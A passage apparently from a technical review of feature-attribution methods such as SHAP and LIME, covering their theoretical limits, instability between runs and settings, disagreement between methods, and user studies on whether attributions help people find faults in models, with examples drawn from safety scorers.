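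Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such mistakes are unavoidable for all methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the same as efficiency, with the total measured from the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

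Suppose the developer wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows near a particular input, for example whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. The developer decides by some rule that uses only the attribution. Let the specificity be the chance that the rule recognises a model with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the chance that it recognises one with the second. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

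specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A developer who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input, that some baseline inputs lie outside the region the developer is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple bends further away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

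Bilodeau and colleagues then construct two models that the developer can't tell apart by their attributions. For example, a scorer might depend only on the share of capital letters in a comment. With only one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the score minus the average score. Two versions of this scorer both give 0.7 to a comment with 30% capitals, but around 30%, the score rises with more capitals in one version and falls in the other. Adjusting the scores for comments with far more or far fewer capitals can give both versions an average score of 0.4. Both then have an attribution of +0.3 for capitals, so any rule that uses only this attribution must give the same answer for both. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

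This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could be used to infer which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and gradients, which the theorem does not cover, were sometimes much better on tabular data but no better than the others on images.

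SHAP still has uses despite the theorem. If the model is linear, SHAP identifies its behaviour exactly. The theorem also concerns only inferences about how the output changes near an input, so a developer who just wants to divide the score among its parts still gets the division that SHAP is defined to give. Nor does the theorem directly apply to words. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that can be masked has only two, present or absent.

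The same ambiguity exists for words, however, as two invented scorers show:

| Words left in | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| attack | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| plan | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| attack, plan | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For both scorers, the Shapley value is +0.20 for "attack" and +0.30 for "plan". Deleting "attack" lowers the first scorer's result from 0.70 to 0.20 but raises the second's from 0.70 to 0.80. A developer who sees only the attributions can't tell whether deleting the word will lower or raise the score.

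Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model about it. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, for example, a developer can try random values of the feature within the range of interest and check whether any of them changes the output by more than a chosen amount. If the output can't change faster than the feature does, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output within a 5% change in one feature. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features change together. With ten features, a developer needs about 20,000 queries for the chance of detection to exceed 90%. For text, the equivalent is to make a controlled edit, such as adding "yall" to many comments, and compare the scores.

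### Credit for features that could not change the verdict

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* and two related papers, all from 2023, criticise SHAP from the standpoint of logic. Huang and Marques-Silva start with sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. They consider only sets that lose this guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

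For some functions, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value, and for others, a relevant feature has a value of exactly zero. Sometimes the irrelevant feature ranks above the relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misleading rankings occur for Boolean functions (whose inputs and output are all yes or no) with any number of variables.

A small rule is enough to produce a misleading ranking. Suppose that a scorer flags a response if it lacks a safety warning, or if it names a poison, a dose and a victim. One response names all three and also includes a warning, so the scorer flags it. The poison, the dose and the victim guarantee this verdict, with or without the warning. No smaller set does, and no set needs the warning, which is therefore irrelevant. The Shapley values are:

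| Feature | Missing features equally likely to be present or absent | Missing features always absent |
|---|---|---|
| poison | +0.234 | +0.25 |
| dose | +0.234 | +0.25 |
| victim | +0.234 | +0.25 |
| warning | −0.266 | −0.75 |

The warning has the largest attribution in absolute value, even though it is the only feature that makes no difference to the verdict. Its attribution is large because the warning would have prevented the flag if one of the other three features had been missing, and the Shapley formula counts all those cases.

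If a developer wants to know why this particular response was flagged, the table points to the wrong feature. It may still be useful for showing that the scorer uses warnings. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to game theory, where any group of players may form. In an explanation, though, some sets of features arguably shouldn't count.

One remedy is to keep Shapley's formula but change the value function, as Letoffe and colleagues proposed in 2025. For example, a set of features can have the value 1 if it guarantees the verdict and 0 otherwise. The poison, the dose and the victim then get 1/3 each, and the warning gets 0. This works well for a short list of rules, but for a guard model the developer would have to prove that no change to the rest of the text could alter the verdict, which is hardly feasible.

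### Whether the verdict was wrong

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision about a person was wrong. The research is very probably Freiesleben, Meding and König's *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). Their proofs cover LIME, counterfactual explanations and Anchors. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, and Anchors looks for a rule that nearly always leads to the same decision for similar inputs. The researchers expect their conclusion to hold for other methods, but they prove nothing about ordinary SHAP values.

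An explanation alone can't show whether a decision was right, because it describes only how the model reached it. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore ask what people can conclude by combining an explanation with their own knowledge. Suppose a loan applicant rightly believes that a higher income should never reduce the chance of a loan, but LIME gives income a negative coefficient. If LIME fits the model closely enough, this proves that the model's probability is wrong for some input close to the applicant's, but not that the decision about the applicant is wrong.

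Their counterexample has one feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x, and the bank approves anyone above 0.5. The bank's model estimates 2x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x from there on, so for large x it gets both the probability and its direction of change wrong. For an applicant at 0.6, the model gives 0.8. LIME fits the model perfectly around that point and correctly reports that the estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. The bank is still right to approve the loan, because the estimate and the true probability of 0.6 are both above 0.5.

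For counterfactual explanations and Anchors, they prove the slightly stronger result that a conflict with correct human knowledge means some nearby decision is wrong, though not necessarily the one being explained. In a real data set of German loans, they found an applicant whom the model rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for one of 1,382. The model is clearly faulty there, but it was a deliberately overfitted decision tree with 68% accuracy, on data where approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time. The example is therefore little evidence of how often good models behave like this. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly concludes that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

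The distinction between a faulty scorer and a wrong verdict also applies to safety scores. A scorer that reacts to "kill" in any context is faulty, but flagging "How do I kill my neighbour?" is still correct. To show that a particular verdict is wrong, the developer needs evidence from outside the explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds.

SHAP and LIME explain one model's score, so they can't tell a developer whether equally good models would disagree. To check, the developer can retrain the scorer several times with different random seeds and other reasonable settings, then compare the verdicts. If seven of ten versions flag a response and three do not, either the three or the seven are wrong, so the estimated chance that a randomly chosen version is wrong is at least 30%. Agreement doesn't show that the verdict is right, because all ten versions may have learned the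 same shortcut.

Another is a mistake in the input. The scorer may have received a truncated response or the wrong prompt, and rerunning it on the correct text may reverse the verdict. The third is information the scorer never had, such as an earlier message showing that a threatening line belongs to a play. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a bank usually can't observe at the time whether an applicant will repay. Evaluators of safety scores are better placed because they can ask people to judge the response against the written policy.

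## How much do explanations vary between runs, settings and methods?

A developer who explains the same safety score twice can get two different lists of words. The difference may come from random sampling, the method's settings, a small change to the text or a different method. Varying one of these at a time shows which is responsible.

### Random sampling

LIME draws a new random set of altered texts each time it runs. Its coefficients depend partly on which texts it draws, because real scorers don't behave like a weighted sum of words. If they did, the surrogate would fit any large set almost perfectly, and the coefficients would hardly change between runs.

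Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on individual newsgroup posts. For some posts, the chosen words could differ between runs, and many were uninformative. For one post about encryption, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run, which the researchers thought made the classifier seem very credible. But Netcom was an internet provider and Sternlight appears to be a poster's surname, so the classifier may have learned who wrote the posts.

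Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate how much a coefficient varies between runs:

variance ≈ 4s² ÷ (w × N)

Here N is the number of altered inputs, w is their average kernel weight, and s² is the surrogate's average squared error. The formula assumes that LIME masks each feature half the time. It implies that a worse fit makes the coefficients noisier, and that halving the margin of error takes four times as many altered inputs.

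For the Linux prompt, the equal-weight surrogate has an average squared error of 0.14375 ÷ 8, or about 0.018. With 100 randomly drawn versions, the 95% margin on each coefficient is about ±0.05. The intervals for "process" (−0.25 to −0.15) and "Linux" (−0.20 to −0.10) overlap, so the developer can't be sure which word matters more. With 5,000 versions, the margin is ±0.007, which is small enough to show that "process" matters more.

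Slack and colleagues found the same problem in data on criminal defendants, where LIME gave contradictory explanations of one prediction when run with 100 and with 2,000 altered inputs. The number needed to reach a given precision also differs greatly between cases. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the loosest precision target required between 200 and 5,000 additional altered inputs, and stricter targets required up to 20,000.

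KernelSHAP also has sampling noise unless the text is short enough to score every subset. SHAP's hierarchical method draws no random samples, so repeated runs with the same settings give identical results if the scorer is deterministic. A language-model judge may not be deterministic, and Naudot and colleagues show how changes in its answers affect Shapley values.

### Two stability indices

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes running LIME several times on the same input and calculating two measures of stability, each between 0 and 100.

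The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently LIME selects the same features across runs. It is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose two runs select "kill", "process" and "Linux", and a third selects "kill", "process" and "on". The three pairs share 3/3, 2/3 and 2/3 of their words, so the VSI is 78%.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether a feature's coefficients agree across runs. The developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient in each run and counts how many pairs of intervals overlap. If the intervals for "kill" are 0.25 to 0.35, 0.28 to 0.38 and 0.37 to 0.47, two of the three pairs overlap, so the word scores 67 out of 100. The CSI is the average over all selected features.

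Smaller samples give wider intervals, which overlap more easily, so the CSI can be high even when the coefficients are imprecise. The developer should also report the width of the intervals.

Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on a loan applicant's credit prediction. The explanations were consistent with one choice of settings, but differed on every run when the kernel width and penalty were badly chosen. The researchers tested their stability indices only on tabular data, but the indices also work for text if the surrogate is a ridge regression, the LIME library's default.

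### Settings

A narrow kernel gives most altered inputs almost no weight, so the regression depends on few of them and varies more between runs. A wide kernel uses more of them but includes inputs far from the original, where the scorer may behave differently. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, measured this trade-off on a simple curve. As they widened the kernel, the CSI tended to rise and R², the measure of the surrogate's fit, tended to fall.

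With OptiLIME, the user sets a minimum R², such as 0.9, and the method searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. Visani and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts the risk of death from medical data. The model was probably less linear around one of the two people they show, so the search ended at a narrower kernel and the stability indices were low. If a scorer is strongly non-linear around a text, no kernel width makes LIME both stable and close-fitting. For the Linux prompt, LIME's default weights and equal weights both gave an R² below 0.7, so a target of 0.9 would rule out both.

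The search tries dozens of kernel widths, but LIME's altered texts don't depend on the width, so a developer can score one set of texts and reuse the scores for every width. This saves time when the scorer is slow.

The trade-off isn't always so regular. Gaudel and colleagues found that R² for two wines never exceeded 0.6 and did not change steadily with the kernel width. Widening the kernel from 0.75 to 100 also changed how the features ranked. *OptiLIME* adds that LIME's ridge penalty helps push the coefficients to zero at very narrow widths, because it can outweigh the small weighted errors. It recommends removing the penalty, since LIME's data contains no random noise for it to control.

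Changing the width can also change which features LIME identifies. Zhang and colleagues created artificial data in which some features determined which region an input belonged to, and others determined its label within that region. For one input, LIME with its default setting picked out the features that separated the regions. When they sampled ten times closer to the input, LIME found the three features that determined the label within its region.

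Other settings matter for text too. Bastings and colleagues varied the symbol that replaces masked words, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues varied the scalarizer. More samples would not remove the differences these settings cause, because each choice of setting defines a slightly different quantity to estimate.

### Small changes to the text

If a developer changes "How do I kill a process" to "How can I kill a process", the explanation should stay nearly the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with a ratio:

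L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ close to x

The ratio is the distance between the two explanations divided by the distance between the two inputs. If the attributions move by 0.3 when the input moves by 0.1, the ratio is 3. No particular value counts as good, so the measure is useful only for comparing methods.

LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Adding a little noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the predicted probability but dramatically changed some explanations, including LIME's. Methods that alter the input were generally less stable than those that use the model's gradients. If anything, the test favoured LIME and SHAP, because the search for the worst case used only 40 evaluations for them and 200 for the other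 methods.

Part of LIME's instability in such tests may be sampling noise. Its explanations differ between runs even on the same input, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance between two similar texts gives a large ratio. A developer can largely avoid this by using the same masking patterns for both texts.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not test text, where an input can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. But they also propose a version of their measure that compares only nearby real examples, which suits prompts better. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, likewise argue that altered inputs should resemble real data. For a safety scorer, that favours natural rewordings over random typing errors. They left LIME and SHAP out of their tests because they considered both already known to be unstable.

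### Unstable explanations and unstable scorers

An explanation may change because the scorer itself reacts differently to the new wording. Suppose that the change from "do" to "can" leaves seven of the eight scores in the Linux example as they were, but the text with only "kill" left in scores 0.40 instead of 0.80. The complete prompt still scores 0.15. The exact Shapley values nevertheless change:

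| | "kill" | "process" | "Linux" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I ..." | +0.333 | −0.167 | −0.117 |
| "How can I ..." | +0.200 | −0.100 | −0.050 |

The explanation changed because the scorer is unstable on a fragment, even though its score for the complete prompt is stable. Sampling noise played no part. To find the cause, the developer can mask the same words in both texts and compare each pair of scores. If the scores match but the attributions still differ, the difference comes from the sampling or the settings.

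Two theorems limit how much an explanation can change between nearby inputs, based on how much the model's output changes, though both concern numerical inputs rather than words. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if a model's output usually changes by at most L times the distance between nearby inputs, its exact SHAP values usually change by at most 2L√d times that distance, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, this limit is 20 times the model's own. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a similar limit for a variant of LIME, equal to the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the altered inputs. Doubling σ halves the limit, which is consistent with the results of *OptiLIME*.

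An explanation's purpose determines whether it should be stable when the scorer is not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including irrelevant noise, while someone learning about the subject being modelled should prefer an explanation that leaves the noise out. A developer auditing a safety scorer is debugging, so an explanation that smoothed away the scorer's erratic reaction to "kill" would hide a fault.

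### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought attribution sizes could not be compared across methods.

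Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The table shows the results for the KernelSHAP values and LIME's default coefficients on the Linux prompt. From largest to smallest absolute size, the order of the words is "kill", "process", "Linux" for KernelSHAP and "process", "Linux", "kill" for LIME.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top two words that both methods include | 0.5 |
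| Rank agreement | The same, but the word must also have the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | The same as feature agreement, but the sign must also match | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Both rank and sign must match | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the complete rankings, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of word pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.33 |

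They then compared six methods on an LSTM classifier that sorted news sentences by topic with 91% accuracy. For the top 11 words, a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's rankings of all the words correlated with those of other methods at 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's at 0.2 to 0.4.

Rank agreement makes the disagreement look worse than it is. If one method puts a new word first and otherwise copies the other's ranking, ten of the top 11 words are the same, but rank agreement is 0 because no word keeps its position. Random rankings of 44 words would have a feature agreement of 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02. Some of KernelSHAP's disagreement may also be sampling noise, because it used only 500 altered versions of each sentence, although the researchers found that using more made little difference.

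LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on images when the features were large segments of the picture (feature agreement of 0.95). They may therefore also agree better on text when the features are sentences rather than single words, but the study did not test that.

More recent studies also found differences between SHAP and LIME. In the prompt-safety study by Islam and Surdeanu, SHAP matched the word labels better than LIME did for the same classifier and prompts, so the two methods can't have marked the same words. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall. However, the correlation between their rankings of those eight was only 0.43, which is not statistically significant with so few features. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

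Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods share a value function, a baseline and a way of altering the input. LIME and SHAP don't meet this condition for text at their default settings, because LIME deletes masked words and SHAP replaces them. The paper advises checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions.

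Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When a disagreement involved KernelSHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Of 14 participants who had seen such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to settle them and two proposed measuring faithfulness or something similar. Choosing by intuition is risky in an audit because the auditor may discard the explanation that reveals a shortcut.

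Agreement between explanation methods can also be misleading, because a developer can adjust how much the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by making agreement part of a model's training objective.

### Remedies

Slack and colleagues propose BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which report a range for each attribution instead of a single number. With 100 altered inputs, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the value from a run with 10,000 altered inputs in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset. BayesSHAP's intervals did so in 88% to 98% of cases. The tests covered tabular data and images but not text.

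The two new methods also need fewer scorer calls because they choose the altered inputs the surrogate is most uncertain about. In one image test, the results settled after a couple of hundred calls, while random sampling needed more than 1,000. When the inputs changed slightly, the new methods' explanations were on average 53% more stable than those from ordinary LIME and SHAP.

If the developer needs only the top few words, verifying their ranking is enough. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tests how many of the top ranks are reliable given sampling noise. In its experiments on Shapley estimates, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of inputs at the 5% error level. Those rankings might look definite in a report, but another run could put a different feature first. The developer can take more samples or report only that "kill" and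 "process" are the top two, without saying which ranks first.

A simpler approach is to run the method ten times with different random seeds and report only the words that make the top five every time, with the same sign. A word that makes the top five in 80% of runs has only an 11% chance of doing so in all ten, while one that makes it in 99% of runs has a 90% chance. The developer can also average the ten runs, which cuts the sampling error to about a third of a single run's. Ten runs may take too long if the judge is slow. *PLEX* (2025) calculates word importance from a language model's embeddings, without using altered texts, but this requires access to the scorer's internals.

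### Stable but unfaithful explanations

These remedies all address sampling noise, but none corrects a bad definition of the attribution. As the number of samples grows, LIME's default coefficient for "kill" settles at +0.11, and its interval shrinks around that value. The developer can't learn from the narrow interval that "kill" alone raises the score by 0.70. In their tests, Slack and colleagues also take the "true" value to be what LIME or SHAP would give with many more samples. Visani and colleagues warn that LIME may give consistent explanations that are still far from the model's behavior.

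Choosing an explanation method by stability alone can rule out the most accurate one. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple classifiers whose correct explanations can be calculated. LIME was the least stable of the three but came closest to the correct explanations.

A model's owner can also make LIME and SHAP explanations misleading on purpose.

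## Do people find more faults in a model when shown attributions?

In one well-known experiment, people found a planted fault more often after seeing LIME explanations, but the experiment had no control group. Later studies with other faults and explanation methods found smaller benefits or none. A 2025 review by researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that under 1% of papers on explainable AI had tested their claims on people.

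### The husky and wolf experiment

For the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad image classifier. They trained it on 20 photos of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

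The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and a majority decided whether a student had named snow or the background:

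| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may have come from asking the students twice. Nobody viewed the photos twice without explanations, and students who hear the same question again may suspect they missed something the first time. Lower trust was the right response because this classifier was bad, but the students never rated a good one, so the experiment can't show whether LIME would have made them distrust that too.

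The model's reliance on snow was also an unusually easy fault to find. Snow determined every prediction, it filled a large part of the picture, and everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf. A shortcut such as "yall" affects only the few comments that contain it, and a developer who doesn't know the dialect may not recognise it as a shortcut.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an experiment with text, in which crowd workers compared two classifiers for the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original posts, and the other on a version with many of the misleading features removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone who relied on the usual test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier.

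The workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for at most six posts and with at most six words per explanation. They were good at picking the better classifier, and did best with LIME. They also did better when an algorithm chose posts whose explanations covered many important words without repetition than when the posts were random. A developer with time to read only a few explanations could select them the same way. This experiment had no group without explanations either, and choosing between two classifiers is easier than noticing a fault in one.

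### Data scientists using SHAP

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied conditions closer to a developer's normal work. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then built these problems into a task for 11 others at a large technology company. Each participant received a notebook with 1994 census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and an explanation tool.

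Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and can therefore be read directly. All of them answered a question about each problem, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further:

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| The age of 10% of the high earners had been replaced with 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
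| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| The data was from 1994 and might not suit a current model | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed an average of 2.5 out of six problems. A data scientist can recognise two of these, old data and a small sample, without much help from an explanation tool. Participants noticed the other four in only 11 of 44 cases (25%), even though the questions directed them to the affected features.

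The participants were nevertheless confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Some used the charts to explain away what they should have investigated. One participant saw the spike in income at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The false charts made participants less confident that the model was reasonable, but not less confident that the explanations were. Few people in any group mentioned suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across all groups, 18.3% rated the model's readiness to deploy as low, 14.2% were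 neutral, and about two thirds considered it ready.

Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, but the two tools also explained different kinds of model. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

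Data scientists can miss most of the faults while using SHAP or a GAM, but neither study had a group without a tool, so we can't tell whether they would have found more or fewer without one. Both studies also used tables of numbers and categories rather than text.

### Rating faulty image models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw dog photos, the model's predictions and maps of the pixels that mattered most to those predictions. They rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

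The maps came from three methods that use the model's gradients: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients. The median ratings for three of the five models were:

| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

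Participants clearly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but most did so because its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on the background. Most said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Those who used Integrated Gradients gave it the same median rating as the sound model.

The study compared faulty and sound models, and every participant saw attribution maps, so it can't show how people would have rated the models from the predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could easily recognise dog breeds. The same may be true of safety scores, since a developer can often tell that advice about a frozen computer is harmless without seeing an attribution.

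A larger study added the missing control group. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group explicitly about possible shortcuts and did not tell the other. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, this time for deployment. They saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user has chosen, such as a striped pattern. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The median ratings were:

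| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who had not been told about the shortcut, because a median rating of 3 is neutral, not a rejection. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model. Requiring rejection is the right standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, but it overlooks a smaller benefit. Without any warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both at 4. People who saw influence functions rated both at 3, so that method seems to have made them more doubtful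 without helping them tell the models apart.

Neither study showed people SHAP or LIME. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues showed participants three methods chosen to represent a larger set. They grouped LIME and SHAP with plain gradients and SmoothGrad because they regard LIME and SHAP as approximations of the gradient. They also tested LIME and KernelSHAP without participants, and both methods highlighted the misleading background. Most participants saw that the maps they were shown highlighted the wrong area but did not conclude that the model was unfit for sale, so a method that does well in a test without people may still not lead people to a good decision.

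### Why it helps to suspect the fault

An attribution can only give credit to something in the input being explained. In one of the 2022 tests without participants, the model used a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands as a shortcut, treating the tag as a sign of one age group. To confirm this with attributions, a developer has to explain the score for that age group on images that contain the tag. A developer can collect such images if they already suspect the tag, but otherwise they may never explain one.

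The same is true of rare words. If a shortcut word occurs in 1% of comments and the developer reads explanations of 50 random comments, the chance that any of them contains the word is only about 40%. Even then, the developer sees it once, among many other highlighted words. A developer who already suspects the word can read explanations of 50 comments that all contain it.

Attribution maps for images without the tag gave little sign of the fault. For three of the four methods, these maps differed considerably between the faulty and the sound model (a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical), but a developer normally has only one model and can't make this comparison. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation method on this task.

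The developer must also recognise that the highlighted feature is irrelevant, which Adebayo and colleagues note ultimately takes knowledge of the subject. A warning supplies part of that knowledge. Without a warning, people may invent a reason for what they see, as the data scientist did with the spike at age 38.

Developers can miss some faults even when they suspect them. The attribution methods did not reliably reveal a model's reliance on a blurred background, because blur isn't an object that a map can highlight. A scorer that reacts to a response's length or formality poses a similar problem, since neither is a property of any single word.

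Attributions can also make a false suspicion look correct. On dog photos with an added tag, SmoothGrad's maps were almost as similar to a map highlighting only the tag when the model did not rely on the tag (0.73) as when it did (0.76). This may be why a warning did not help the SmoothGrad group. SHAP and LIME should be less prone to this error on text, because masking a word that the scorer ignores leaves the score unchanged.

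People who already suspect a shortcut also have less need for attributions, because they can test for it with a controlled edit. Adebayo and colleagues did this to verify that their faulty models relied on a shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and called the model faulty if more than 85% of these images then switched to the shortcut's class, and sound if fewer than 10% did. The best reason to use attributions is therefore to find faults that nobody suspects, but the evidence from studies with people is weakest for this use.

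### Satisfaction, confidence and prediction

Many studies measure whether people like an explanation or feel that it helps, which is weak evidence of whether they find more faults. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users group words into features and then calculates KernelSHAP attributions for those groups. It also runs deletion tests on the attributions, so that users don't trust an explanation just because they expected it.

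In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that served only steak tartare to a customer who loved steak but wouldn't eat raw meat. It correctly said no. Attributions to whole sentences gave only a rough idea of the reason, so the user split the sentences into phrases such as "signature and only dish". The explanation's faithfulness score rose from 0.77 to 0.96, and the user concluded that the model had reasoned correctly.

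Ten people tried the tool, six of them with machine-learning experience. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users rated how much it helped them understand the language model at 5.8 and the novices at 6.3, but the novices rated its ease of use at only 3.0. Four experts then compared the users' explanations with two automatic ones and chose the most helpful. On average across five tasks, they preferred the user-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and the one from SHAP's hierarchical method 8%.

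Grouping words by hand looks promising for long responses, where single words make poor features. But participants didn't have to find faults, so the study can't show whether the explanations they preferred would have helped them find any. A user who separates out the phrases that seem relevant may also miss a shortcut in the words left grouped together.

Confidence can rise without any improvement in judgement. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation of that answer, and could change their own answer each time. The explanation was either written by a language model or a heatmap made by masking parts of the picture:

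| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
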